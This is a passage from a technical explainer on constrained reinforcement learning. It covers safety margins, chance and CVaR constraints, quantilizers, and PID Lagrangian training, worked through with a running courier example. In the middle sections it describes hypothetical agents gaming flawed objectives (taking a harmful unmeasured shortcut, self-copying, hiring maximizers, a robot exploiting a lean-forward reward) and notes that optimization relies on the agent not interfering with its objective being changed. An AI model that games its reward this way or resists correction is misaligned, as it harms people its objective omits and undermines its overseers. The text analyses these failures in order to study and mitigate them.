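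SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²),

which is the same as without any limit. If it may not exceed the limit at all, the number is on the order of

SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²).

The paper also proves that no method can do better than the second rate, apart from logarithmic factors. With γ = 0.99, ζ can be at most 100. If ζ is 10, ruling out violations takes about 100 times as many samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This is because a small error in estimating cost can make the best policy look infeasible, and when little slack is available, avoiding that policy can lose a lot of reward. So the designer has to estimate cost more precisely than reward.

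| Work | Samples or rounds for a reward error of ε | Where the violation is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | 1/ε³ rounds, or 1/ε² if strongly concave | On average over training |
| Bai and colleagues, 2021 | 1/ε² samples | On average over possible runs |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | 1/ε⁴ samples | On average over training |
| Vaswani and colleagues | 1/(ε²ζ²) samples | In the returned policy, with high probability |

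Later papers find a similar pattern in other settings. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) studies an agent that learns by acting in episodes of H steps, instead of by querying a simulator about any state. The number of samples is on the order of SAH³/ε² if small violations are acceptable and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) if they are not. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) notes that ζ is hard to estimate in practice. Any positive lower bound on ζ can be used instead, but a smaller bound requires more samples.

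These theorems give more guidance on how a margin should shrink than on how large it should be. The 2021 formula for κ contains a constant that the theorem does not specify. In an experiment with a queue of up to five customers, Bai and colleagues set it to 0.02. Over 200 runs, the average policy then stayed inside both limits and earned about as much reward as it did without a margin.

Other results give an explicit margin, but they assume the designer can collect as much data as necessary. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) tightens the limit by εζ/32, so the designer first decides how much reward to give up and then gathers enough data for the errors to fit within the margin. The employer often has to start instead with a fixed record of trips and work out how large a margin its errors require.

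### A margin for a given risk

Suppose the employer's estimate of expected cost has a standard error of 5, roughly what you would get from nine trips if about half cost 10 and the rest cost 40. The employer wants at most a 5% chance that the true expected cost exceeds 25. A limit on the probability of a violation is called a chance constraint.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, 5% of them are larger than 1.645 standard errors on the dangerous side. The margin is then 1.645 × 5, or about 8.2, so the courier has to keep its estimated cost to 16.8. The fast share falls from 50% to about 23%. With a shadow price of 0.133, the margin lowers the reward by 1.1, from 8 to 6.9.

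The Gaussian margin is too small if large errors are more common than the normal distribution implies. Cantelli's inequality avoids that assumption. For any distribution with standard deviation σ, the probability of a value at least m above the mean is at most

σ² / (σ² + m²).

Setting this equal to the tolerated probability α gives a margin of m = σ√((1 − α)/α). For α = 5% and σ = 5, the margin is 5 × √19, or about 21.8. The courier's expected cost would have to be at most 3.2, which no policy can achieve because even the slow route costs 10.

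| Tolerated risk | Gaussian margin | Reward given up | Cantelli margin | Reward given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.4 | 0.85 | 15.0 | 2.00 |
| 5% | 8.2 | 1.10 | 21.8 | Impossible |
| 1% | 11.6 | 1.55 | 49.7 | Impossible |

Even if the courier takes the slow route every day, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that the risk is at most 10%. With Gaussian errors, the same policy would have a risk of about 0.1%. The first figure is higher because it relies only on the standard deviation. For an average over many trips, the Gaussian figure is usually more realistic, because averages of many independent quantities are approximately normal. But nine trips are too few to rely on this, especially for risks as low as 1%.

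Both margins are valid only if the employer chose one policy before looking at the data. If the courier picks the best of ten plans, the chance that at least one of the ten estimates is too low by more than m is up to ten times as high as for a single plan. To keep the total risk at 5%, the employer would have to allow only 0.5% for each plan, which raises the Gaussian margin to 12.9 and the lost reward to 1.7. Engineers' safety factors and the confidence margins some researchers use when training language models are also meant to keep such errors from becoming violations.

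### Limits on bad outcomes

Even when the employer knows the average cost exactly, costs vary from trip to trip. A designer who cares about individual bad outcomes can apply a chance constraint to the cost of each trip, for example by requiring that at most 10% of trips cost more than 25. The cost that only a fraction α of outcomes exceed is called the value at risk (VaR), so this requirement limits the VaR to 25 for α = 10%.

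A VaR limit ignores how bad the worst outcomes are. If one trip in ten may exceed 25, it makes no difference whether that trip costs 40 or 4,000. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes this into account by averaging the cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. It can be calculated as

CVaR = the minimum over η of (η + E[max(C − η, 0)]/α),

where C is the cost of an outcome and the VaR is a value of η that attains the minimum. Keeping the CVaR within a limit also keeps the VaR within it.

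*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) orders these limits by strictness. Any policy that passes the Cantelli test also passes the CVaR test, and any that passes the CVaR test also meets the original chance constraint. The courier's trips illustrate this order for a limit of 25 and a tolerated risk of 10%.

| Limit of 25 applies to | Largest share of fast trips | Expected cost | Reward |
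|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 50% | 25.0 | 8.0 |
| VaR at 10% | 10% | 13.0 | 6.4 |
| CVaR at 10% | 5% | 11.5 | 6.2 |
| Cantelli bound at 10% | 2.6% | 10.8 | 6.1 |

With a fast share of 5%, half of the worst tenth of trips cost 40 and the other half cost 10, so they average exactly 25. In every row, the courier uses all of the limit that applies. A stricter limit creates slack relative to the average-cost limit of 25, but the policy is still at the edge of the stricter limit.

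### Training with Cantelli's inequality

Tangri and Calliess use the Cantelli bound in a training method called Canary. It extends Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the algorithm that limits how far a policy can exceed its constraint in a single update. Canary estimates the mean and variance of the total cost per episode, and requires the mean to be far enough below the limit that the Cantelli bound keeps the risk of exceeding it to a chosen level. For a risk of 2%, the mean has to be 7 standard deviations below the limit, compared with about 2.05 if the cost is assumed to be Gaussian.

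Besides its cautious formula, the method has a statistical advantage. With 1,000 episodes and a risk level of 2%, a CVaR estimate uses only the 20 worst episodes, while Canary's estimates use every episode with a nonzero cost. The paper proves that as the risk level becomes stricter, the relative error of the CVaR estimate grows while that of the Cantelli estimate stays bounded, if costs are common enough and some technical conditions hold.

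Another theorem bounds how far one update can exceed the Cantelli constraint. The bound becomes very loose when the discount factor for costs is close to 1. Like the original CPO guarantee, it also doesn't account for errors in the estimates, so it cannot replace a margin for estimation error.

The researchers trained each method 30 times on three simulated tasks, with a tolerated risk of 2% per episode. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot must run forward on a limited battery. In PointGoal, a robot steers around hazards to a target. In IcyLake, an agent crosses a small grid while avoiding icy tiles. The table compares Canary with CVaR-CPO, which limits CVaR, and PPO, which has no limit. The figures are averages over the second half of training.

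| Task | Method | Episodes over the limit | Runs that met the 2% target | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| EcoAnt | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| EcoAnt | PPO | 69.4% | 0% | 1,321 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| PointGoal | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| PointGoal | PPO | 51.2% | 0% | 69.0 |
| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| IcyLake | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
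| IcyLake | PPO | 30.8% | 0% | 1.00 |

Canary had the lowest violation rate on all three tasks, but it gave up a lot of reward. On EcoAnt, a version of CPO that directly limits the violation rate earned a reward of 203, two and a half times as much as Canary, with 3.0% of episodes over the limit. That version missed the 2% target in every run, so its reward is not a fair measure of what a policy at exactly 2% could earn. Still, Canary's violation rate was a tenth of what the designer asked for, which suggests that much of its caution on this task was unnecessary.

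Tangri and Calliess trace the caution on EcoAnt and PointGoal to the Cantelli bound. No run in either environment fully satisfied the Cantelli constraint, which required the mean cost to be 7 standard deviations below the limit. It was typically 6.1 and 5.0 below, respectively, yet most runs met the 2% target because the bound is so conservative. On IcyLake, the method left additional slack, with 22 of the 30 runs stopping strictly inside the Cantelli constraint.

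The same figures are evidence against the Gaussian assumption for single episodes. Under a normal distribution, the violation rate would be around one in a billion at a distance of 6.1 standard deviations and one in ten million at 5.0. The actual rates were about two million and thirty thousand times higher, respectively. A designer who uses a normal distribution to set a margin for rare outcomes can therefore badly underestimate the risk, although the comparison is less relevant to the error in a long-run average.

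### Weighing a margin against its cost

Each of these calculations starts from a tolerated risk, such as 5%, but does not say why that risk is the right one. The employer can derive it by comparing the reward lost to the margin with the harm it prevents. Let λ be the shadow price, σ the standard error and L the loss from running over the limit, in the same units as the reward per trip. With Gaussian errors, the best margin m minimizes

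λm + L × P(error > m).

Adding one more point of margin lowers the reward by λ and reduces the expected loss by L times the probability density of the error at m. At the best margin the two are equal, which gives

m = σ × √(2 ln(L / (λσ√(2π)))).

For the courier, λ = 0.133 and σ = 5. With L = 20, the best margin is about 11.1. It leaves a violation risk of 1.3% and lowers the reward by about 1.5.

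| Loss L | Best margin | Violation risk | Reward given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 0.99 |
| 20 | 11.1 | 1.3% | 1.49 |
| 100 | 14.3 | 0.2% | 1.91 |

The margin depends only weakly on L. It less than doubles when L rises from 5 to 100, so two people who disagree widely about how bad a violation is may still roughly agree on the margin. When L is above about 150, the formula gives a margin of more than 15 points, and the courier does best to take the slow route every day. When L is below about 1.7, the formula has no solution, because the lost reward outweighs the benefit of any margin.

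Better measurement makes more of a difference. If the employer records 36 trips instead of nine, the standard error falls to 2.5 and the best margin for L = 20 falls to 6.3. The combined loss from the margin and the remaining risk drops from about 1.74 to 0.96 per trip. An employer who doesn't know the shape of the errors needs a larger margin. At L = 20, relying only on Cantelli's inequality would lead the employer to put the courier on the slow route every day.

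The employer can measure some of these inputs. The standard error comes from the record of trips, and the shadow price comes from the Lagrange multiplier or from solving the problem again with a slightly different limit. The employer can also learn something about the shape of the errors from data, though little about very rare ones. The limit d and the loss L are value judgments, and so is the decision to treat every violation as equally bad.

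That last judgment can change the answer considerably. Suppose instead that harm grows with the excess, by k units of reward for each point over the limit. The best margin then makes the violation risk equal to λ/k. With k = 1, the risk should be 13% and the margin about 5.5. A tolerated risk of 5% is right only if k is about 2.7, or 20 times the shadow price. If each violation causes a fixed loss L, the same 5% implies that L is about 6.5. An employer who picks 5% by convention is therefore making an unstated assumption about how much harm violations do.

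### The edge of the tightened limit

If the courier trains with a margin of 11.1, its training limit is 13.9. The fast route still earns the most and breaks this limit, so the boundary theorem still applies. The best policy takes the fast route about 13% of the time and earns 6.5. Its estimated cost is exactly 13.9, which leaves slack under the employer's real limit but none under the training limit.

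The margin therefore protects only against the errors that the employer allowed for. Suppose a fault in the records later makes the cost of every trip appear 3 points lower than it is. The estimated cost drops to 10.9, and a courier who still maximizes reward takes the fast route more often until the estimate is back at 13.9. The true cost is then 16.9, and 3 points of the margin are gone. A courier content with a reward of 6.5 would have no reason to change the schedule.

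## Weakening the optimizer instead of moving the limit

A margin protects only against errors in costs that the employer measures. Suppose the courier discovers a shortcut through a park full of pedestrians that pays 9 per trip. The employer measures only traffic risk, so the shortcut's recorded cost is 10, the same as the slow route's, and the courier has no reason to take the slow route. Under the limit of 25, the best policy splits trips evenly between the fast route and the park and earns 9.5. If the employer adds a margin of 11.1, the training limit drops to 13.9. The fast route's share of trips then falls to 13% and the park's rises to 87%, which reduces traffic risk but increases the danger to pedestrians.

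Critics object that safety margins don't fix the underlying problem. A maximizer tends toward whatever harm the cost measure omits, and a tighter limit on the measured harm can strengthen that tendency. The alternative is to weaken the optimization.

### What an objective leaves out

The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". This happens because changing an omitted variable does not itself lower the objective, so even a tiny gain in the objective justifies a large change in that variable. If people care about the omitted variable, the result may be very bad.

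The word "often" is needed because, as *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* argues in reply, the claim is not obviously true in every case. It is likely to hold when an agent pushes some variable to values that would not occur naturally, but it may fail if the variables only have to reach plausible values. For example, a courier who needs to earn only 6 per trip can take the slow route and stay out of the park.

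Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, proposed a broader hypothesis called edge instantiation. According to Arbital's *Edge instantiation*, the highest-scoring solution to almost any objective people write down will tend to be a strange extreme, far from what they had in mind. For example, an agent asked to fill a cauldron may flood the workshop because its score increases with the amount of water. If the designer then forbids the agent to move more than 50 kilograms, it can build other machines to carry the water. The rule excludes one extreme solution, but the next-best solution is extreme in another way.

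The hypothesis concerns advanced agents that can search through far more strategies than people can check. It also assumes that human values are too complex to write down in full, since otherwise the designer could include everything that matters. According to Arbital, the problem is likely to be much milder in weaker systems, so early fixes may appear to work and then fail in more capable agents.

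### The omitted-variable model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned this concern into a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world, but the agent's objective includes only J of them, with J < L. More of any attribute is better, and each has a minimum. All the attributes draw on a shared resource, so the agent eventually cannot raise one without lowering another. The objective stays fixed, and the agent keeps improving its score until the score reaches or approaches its maximum.

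If the agent settles at a final state, every attribute not included in the reward is at its minimum. If one were higher, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to raise an attribute that is included, and score higher.

Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. People's utility is the sum of the four scores, and the squares of the scores may add up to at most 100. Suppose the scores start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, no score can fall below zero, and the objective is the sum of revenue and engagement.

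| State | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimization helps people at first, and an agent that stopped at the right point would leave them in the best possible state. If it continues to the end, they are worse off than at the start.

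The loss here is modest. For it to become arbitrarily large, at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough, and any sufficiently large change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are a typical cause of the second condition. The assumption that the attributes share a resource probably matters most in practice, because a maximizer has nothing to gain by reducing an unmentioned attribute that doesn't compete with the mentioned ones.

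Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to hold the unmentioned attributes fixed, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain. But in the example, diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 units, so the agent could not improve anything. Holding attributes fixed is also hard when nobody has listed them.

The second remedy is to let people change the objective at regular intervals. Combined with the first, it reaches the best state under the model's assumptions. In the example, the designer could first have the agent optimize revenue and diversity while engagement and well-being stay fixed, which brings revenue and diversity to 5 each. Doing the same for engagement and well-being then raises utility to 20. This approach requires that the agent never interfere with the designer's ability to change its objective.

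*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies objectives that score only outcomes and not the actions that lead to them. It gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective of this kind causes a catastrophe, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, random behavior is safe. For example, a program that made random changes to an energy grid's software would do little damage, because even getting a change accepted takes skill. The paper also proves that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount both prevents catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes, but the designer still has to find that amount.

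### Satisficing and set points

A designer can weaken an agent by asking only for a result that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. The designer can also give the agent a set point, a target it should neither fall short of nor exceed, or cap the reward so anything above the cap earns nothing extra.

None of these objectives rules out extreme actions. Suppose the employer penalizes the courier by the squared difference between each trip's reward and a target of 8. The slow route has a reward of 6 and the fast route 10, so both have a penalty of 4. Going through the park has a reward of 9 and a penalty of only 1, so a courier who minimizes the penalty does it on every trip, even though the target is moderate.

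A capped reward has a similar weakness when outcomes are uncertain. In Arbital's example, an agent earns 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. It could raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by making copies of itself that keep refilling the cauldron. An agent that maximizes expected reward would do this because the expected reward is slightly higher.

A true satisficer would accept any plan with a high enough expected reward, including both the four-bucket plan and the flood, and the requirement does not determine which it picks. If any part of the search maximizes something, that part may determine the choice. Suppose the courier needs an average reward of 8 and, among the policies that achieve it, chooses one with the lowest recorded cost. Only mixtures of the slow route and the park have the lowest cost, 10, so the courier must send at least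 two-thirds of its trips through the park to average 8. A satisficer might also build or hire a maximizer, since that is an effective way to get a good enough result.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule that specifies how to choose among good actions and called it a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the proposal, which works in three steps.

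1. Take a base distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions human couriers take, weighted by how often they take them.
2. Rank the actions by estimated reward.
3. Keep the top fraction q of the distribution and draw an action from it at random, in proportion to the base probabilities.

With q = 1 the agent imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it acts more and more like a maximizer restricted to actions that people sometimes take.

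The safety bound follows from the third step. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Drawing from a fraction q multiplies the probability of each action in it by 1/q and sets the others to zero. An action on the border may be only partly included. So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. If c(a) is any cost that is never negative, then

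Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ D(a)c(a)/q.

The expected cost is at most 1/q times the base cost. The proof does not depend on how the employer measures cost, so the bound also covers harms that nobody has thought of.

Suppose the base distribution consists of 1,000 equally likely delivery plans from past couriers, with estimated rewards spread evenly from 6 to 10. One plan goes through the park and causes hidden harm worth 200 units of reward, so the average hidden harm is 0.2 per trip. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the 100 plans with the highest estimated rewards. In the worst case, the park plan is among those 100. The quantilizer then picks it with a probability of 1%, and the expected harm is 2, ten times the base average.

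| Rule | Average estimated reward | Worst expected hidden harm | Guaranteed net reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any past plan (q = 1) | 8.0 | 0.2 | 7.8 |
| Top 32% | 9.4 | 0.6 | 8.7 |
| Top 10% | 9.8 | 2.0 | 7.8 |
| Top 1% | 10.0 | 20.0 | −10.0 |
| Best plan only | 10.0 | 200.0 | −190.0 |

No other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher estimated reward. If a rule makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution, the guarantee fails when all the harm comes from that action. The guarantee therefore limits each action's probability, and a rule maximizes estimated reward by giving the actions with the highest estimated reward their maximum probability until the probabilities add up to 1.

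The same bound limits how often a quantilizer hands its decisions to a maximizer. If human couriers almost never do this, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does it at most ten times as often.

A satisficer becomes a quantilizer if it draws at random from the acceptable part of a trusted distribution. If 20% of past plans earn enough, sampling them in proportion to their base probabilities is the same as quantilizing with q = 0.2.

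### Language models as a base distribution

A language model already provides a distribution to sample from. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes a simple approximation to a quantilizer, known as best-of-N, that draws N outputs and returns the one with the highest score. An output can be returned only if it is among the N draws, so its probability of being returned is at most N times its base probability. The expected harm is therefore at most N times that of a single draw from the model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) found in experiments that best-of-N comes close to the highest reward theoretically possible for a given KL divergence from the base model.

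The more common KL penalty protects less well against rare outputs. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three outputs.

| Output | Base probability | True acceptability | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The flawed reward slightly favors the third output, which is the worst. Under a KL penalty of weight λ, an output's probability is proportional to its base probability times exp(reward/λ). With λ = 0.04, the third output has a probability of about 6%, and average acceptability rises from 0.74 to 0.86. With λ = 0.005, its probability is about 69%, and average acceptability falls to 0.55. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would produce it at most 20% of the time, however large the error in the reward. A quantilizer with q = 0.02 would always produce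 it, so this protection also depends on the choice of q.

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) proves that the best form of reward for methods that steer a trained model as it generates text is a threshold, and that the best threshold differs from prompt to prompt. When a response can only pass or fail, optimizing with a KL penalty raises the probability of every passing response by the same factor, so the highest-scoring response gains no more than one that barely passes.

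### Experimental evidence

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) tested thresholds, an approach it calls satisficing. The researchers generated responses with a small language model and scored their harmlessness with a learned reward model, on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the responses that scored −12 or higher to be harmless, so they argue that a designer can set a threshold there instead of maximizing the score. Their method, SITAlign, maximizes helpfulness while keeping expected harmlessness above the threshold. On one dataset, it beat the best earlier method for combining several objectives by 22.3% in GPT-4's comparisons of helpfulness, counting ties as successes.

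Despite its name, SITAlign still maximizes subject to a limit. It also subtracts a KL penalty, which weakens the optimization. When the threshold binds, the best policy sits exactly on it, as the boundary theorem predicts. The results show that thresholds can be useful, but they don't test whether satisficing prevents unmeasured harm.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers directly by giving agents a flawed reward in three simulated tasks and scoring them on the real goal. In one task, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but its reward measured only how far it leaned forward. An agent that maximized this reward leaned over and fell. The quantilizers instead learned to imitate the human demonstrations that scored highest on the flawed reward.

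The quantilizers did better than the maximizers in all three tasks. They beat plain imitation of all the demonstrations only in the hopping task, where only the strictest quantilizer (q = 0.01) did so by a substantial margin. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, a car on a hill and a pinball game. The theory predicted the best results for pinball, the only task for which the guarantee held. Carey trained the quantilizers on a limited sample of demonstrations, so they only approximated the rule in the theorem. The experiment is good evidence against maximizing a flawed reward, but weak evidence that quantilizing is better than imitating.

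### What a quantilizer requires

The bound depends on the base distribution. If ordinary couriers cause hidden harm of 5 units per trip, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may cause 50. MIRI notes that when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences, the two may cancel out in the base distribution, but a quantilizer may multiply the bad consequences without keeping the good ones. The guarantee also assumes that the reward estimate does not miss large benefits. Carey proves that if unmeasured effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only exact imitation has a guaranteed minimum.

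Repeated decisions weaken the bound too. If the courier quantilizes each trip separately with q = 0.1, a particular pair of trips can become up to 100 times as likely as in the base distribution, and a particular sequence of ten trips up to ten billion times. The factor for total expected harm is still ten if each trip causes its own harm and the harms add up, but it can be much larger if the harm comes from a pattern, such as ten deliveries in a row that block the same fire exit. The employer could instead quantilize whole schedules. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to Markov decision processes and gives a polynomial-time algorithm, assuming that harms at different steps are independent.

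Training a quantilizer is another obstacle. One contributor to the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, considers it an open problem. Describing a language model as a quantilizer does not solve it. Carey points out that the effective q is then the likelihood that a human would write the given prompt, which is so low that the guarantee is very weak.

*When to use quantilization* (2019) explains that the best q depends on how much hidden harm the base distribution contains and how steeply reward rises toward the top of the ranking. In the example with 1,000 plans, the guaranteed net reward is about 10 − 2q − k/q, where k is the average hidden harm. This is highest at q = √(k/2), or 0.32 for k = 0.2. If k is four times as large, the best q doubles. If k is 2 or more, the best q is 1, so the courier should imitate the base distribution.

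So an employer who picks q = 0.1 because it is a round number assumes something about k without saying so, just as one who picks a 5% violation risk assumes something about the harm of violations. The employer has no list of harms from which to calculate k, but may be able to bound it from the overall record of past couriers, including complaints and injuries of any kind. This is easier than predicting every harm that a maximizer might find.

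### Using both

A margin and a weaker optimizer complement each other when the employer measures one harm imperfectly and another not at all. Suppose human couriers take the slow route on 69% of trips, the fast route on 30% and the park on 1%. The employer can limit average traffic risk and also require that the courier take no route more than ten times as often as human couriers do. The quantilizer's bound follows from this second rule, with q = 0.1.

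| Limit on traffic risk | Cap on each route | Fast | Park | Slow | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | None | 50% | 50% | 0% | 9.5 |
| 13.9 | None | 13% | 87% | 0% | 9.1 |
| 25 | 10 times base | 50% | 10% | 40% | 8.3 |
| 13.9 | 10 times base | 13% | 10% | 77% | 6.8 |

With the cap, the margin no longer pushes the courier into the park. The cap alone would not control traffic risk, because the courier could still take the fast route every day.

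The cap also makes a margin easier to test. Thind and colleagues proved that a margin's coverage of random cases gives no information about the cases a maximizer chooses, but it does give information about the plans a courier with a cap of ten chooses. If a margin fails on 0.5% of plans drawn from the base distribution, it fails on at most 5% of the plans the capped courier chooses. With Gaussian errors and a standard error of 5, the employer needs a margin of 12.9 to guarantee that 5% limit, the same as for a choice among ten plans.

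If the employer measures every harm that matters, a margin is enough, and adding the cap only reduces reward. The cap also adds little protection if the base distribution is dangerous. When both rules apply, the courier still goes to the limit of each, taking the park on exactly 10% of trips and keeping recorded traffic risk at exactly 13.9.

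## Overshoot and oscillation during training

The courier's best permitted policy has an expected cost exactly at the limit of 25, but training may exceed that limit many times before it finds the policy, or may never settle on it. Most methods for constrained problems adjust the Lagrange multiplier, the weight on cost, while the policy is still changing, so each adjustment is based on a policy that is about to be replaced.

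### The multiplier update

Training alternates between two steps. The first improves the policy's reward minus λ times its cost. The second changes the multiplier according to the cost of the new policy:

λ ← max(0, λ + α × (C(π) − d)),

where α is a step size. The multiplier rises when cost is over the limit, falls when it is under, and never goes below zero.

Suppose the courier switches in every round to the best policy at the current multiplier λ. That policy is to go fast every time if λ is below the shadow price of about 0.133, and to go slow every time if λ is above it. With α = 0.004, a fast round adds 0.004 × 15 = 0.06 to the multiplier, and a slow round subtracts the same amount.

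| Round | Multiplier | Route | Cost | Average cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Fast | 40 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 0.06 | Fast | 40 | 40.0 |
| 3 | 0.12 | Fast | 40 | 40.0 |
| 4 | 0.18 | Slow | 10 | 32.5 |
| 5 | 0.12 | Fast | 40 | 34.0 |
| 6 | 0.18 | Slow | 10 | 30.0 |

The multiplier then alternates between 0.12 and 0.18 forever. The courier never uses the half-and-half policy, and no round has a cost of 25, but the average cost approaches 25 and is 25.3 after 100 rounds. This happens because the multiplier λ equals α times the sum of all past excesses, as long as it has never been cut off at zero. The average excess after T rounds is therefore λ/(αT), which is at most 45/T because λ never exceeds 0.18.

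A smaller step size does not help here. With α = 0.0004, the courier takes the fast route for 23 rounds before the multiplier passes 0.133, then switches back and forth as before. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, note a similar problem in the theory, where convergence proofs for such methods have relied on changing the multiplier more slowly than the policy, so training may go through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

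### The average and the last iterate

Training produces a sequence of policy and multiplier pairs, called iterates. Standard results guarantee that the average of the iterates approaches the optimum, but not that the last iterate has any particular property, and designers usually deploy the last policy.

An average of policies can still be useful. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Dong and Wang, 2021) proves that a method of this kind converges at a rate of log(T)/√T over T rounds. The paper also defines a mixing policy, which draws one policy at random before a run and follows it throughout. If an employer gave each of 100 couriers a policy drawn from the later rounds of training, the fleet's average cost would be about 25. But about half the couriers would take the fast route, at a cost of 40, every day they kept the policy.

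In a small problem, the designer can avoid this by averaging the occupancy measures and computing the policy that matches them. This method doesn't carry over to neural networks, because averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their behavior. In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) tried averaging parameters on a problem with only two states, and the averaged network did not converge.

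They also show that the oscillation is easy to miss. They trained a simulated robot to walk while keeping its height below a limit. The learning curve looked stable when averaged over several runs, but within a single run the robot alternated between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground. Stopping training at an arbitrary moment would probably have produced a robot that did one or the other.

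### Training as an oscillator

A real learner changes its policy gradually instead of jumping to the best response. Platt and Barr analyzed this case in 1988, and Stooke and colleagues build on their derivation. Suppose a learner minimizes f(x) subject to g(x) = 0, and that x and λ change continuously:

x′ = −∇f − λ∇g, λ′ = αg(x).

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

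x″ + Ax′ + αg(x)∇g = 0, where A = ∇²f + λ∇²g.

This is the equation of a weight on a spring. The last term pulls x back toward the constraint, and A acts as friction. Platt and Barr proved that if A is positive definite, meaning there is friction in every direction, the system converges to a point that satisfies the constraint. It may oscillate on the way, at a frequency that depends on α.

For the courier, x is the fast share p, f is −(6 + 4p) and g is 30p − 15. Both are straight lines, so their second derivatives are zero and there is no friction at all. The equation becomes

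p″ = −900α(p − 0.5),

and the fast share swings around 50% forever, or until it hits 0% or 100%. Any finite CMDP has the same weakness when written in terms of occupancy measures, because reward and cost are linear in them. A KL penalty adds curvature to f and therefore some friction.

The multiplier update is a form of integral control, in which the correction is proportional to the accumulated error. An integral controller reacts late. The multiplier keeps rising as long as cost is over the limit, so it peaks just as cost returns to the limit. The penalty is then strongest when it is no longer needed, and it pushes cost well below the limit. The multiplier falls until cost rises past the limit again, and the cycle repeats. In a steady oscillation, the multiplier lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle, or 90 degrees. Stooke and colleagues observed this lag while training a simulated four-legged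 robot.

### Proportional and derivative control

Their remedy is PID control, a standard engineering method that adds a proportional and a derivative term to the integral one. Let e be the current excess over the limit. The multiplier is then

λ = max(0, K_P × e + K_I × (sum of past and current e) + K_D × (rise in cost since the last update)),

where K_P, K_I and K_D are constants that the designer chooses. The running sum cannot fall below zero, and the last term ignores decreases in cost. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary update.

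The proportional term responds to an excess immediately and provides the missing friction. The courier's equation becomes

p″ + 900K_P p′ + 900K_I(p − 0.5) = 0.

With K_I = 0.004, any K_P above about 0.0042 removes the swings completely. The integral term is still necessary, because without it the multiplier could stay at 0.133 only if the cost stayed above the limit. With K_P = 0.1, the excess would be 1.33, and the courier would settle at a cost of 26.3.

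The derivative term responds to rising cost before cost reaches the limit. In the courier's linear problem, it would only slow the swings. In the experiments, it removed overshoot and made cost rise more slowly toward the limit, which would give anyone monitoring the system more time to step in.

Stooke and colleagues ran these experiments in Safety Gym, with robots ranging from a simple moving point to a four-legged machine with 12 joints. A robot earns a small reward for moving toward a goal and a large one for reaching it. Each time it reaches a goal, a new one appears, until the episode ends at 1,000 steps. Hazards appear at random places, often on the way to the goal, so reward and safety conflict.

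To compare methods, the researchers plotted final reward against total violation, the sum of all excesses over the limit during training. Policies under the limit do not offset those over it in this sum, so the total can be large even when the average excess is small. After 100 rounds, the courier who keeps switching routes has an average excess of only 0.3 but a total violation of 765.

With integral control alone, a large enough integral gain, K_I, removed the oscillations but reduced the reward, apparently because the penalty kept jumping between extremes. Adding a proportional term gave combinations of high reward and low total violation that no setting of K_I could reach by itself. The proportional term reduced total violation over a wide range of K_I in all four environments. Each result was averaged over four runs.

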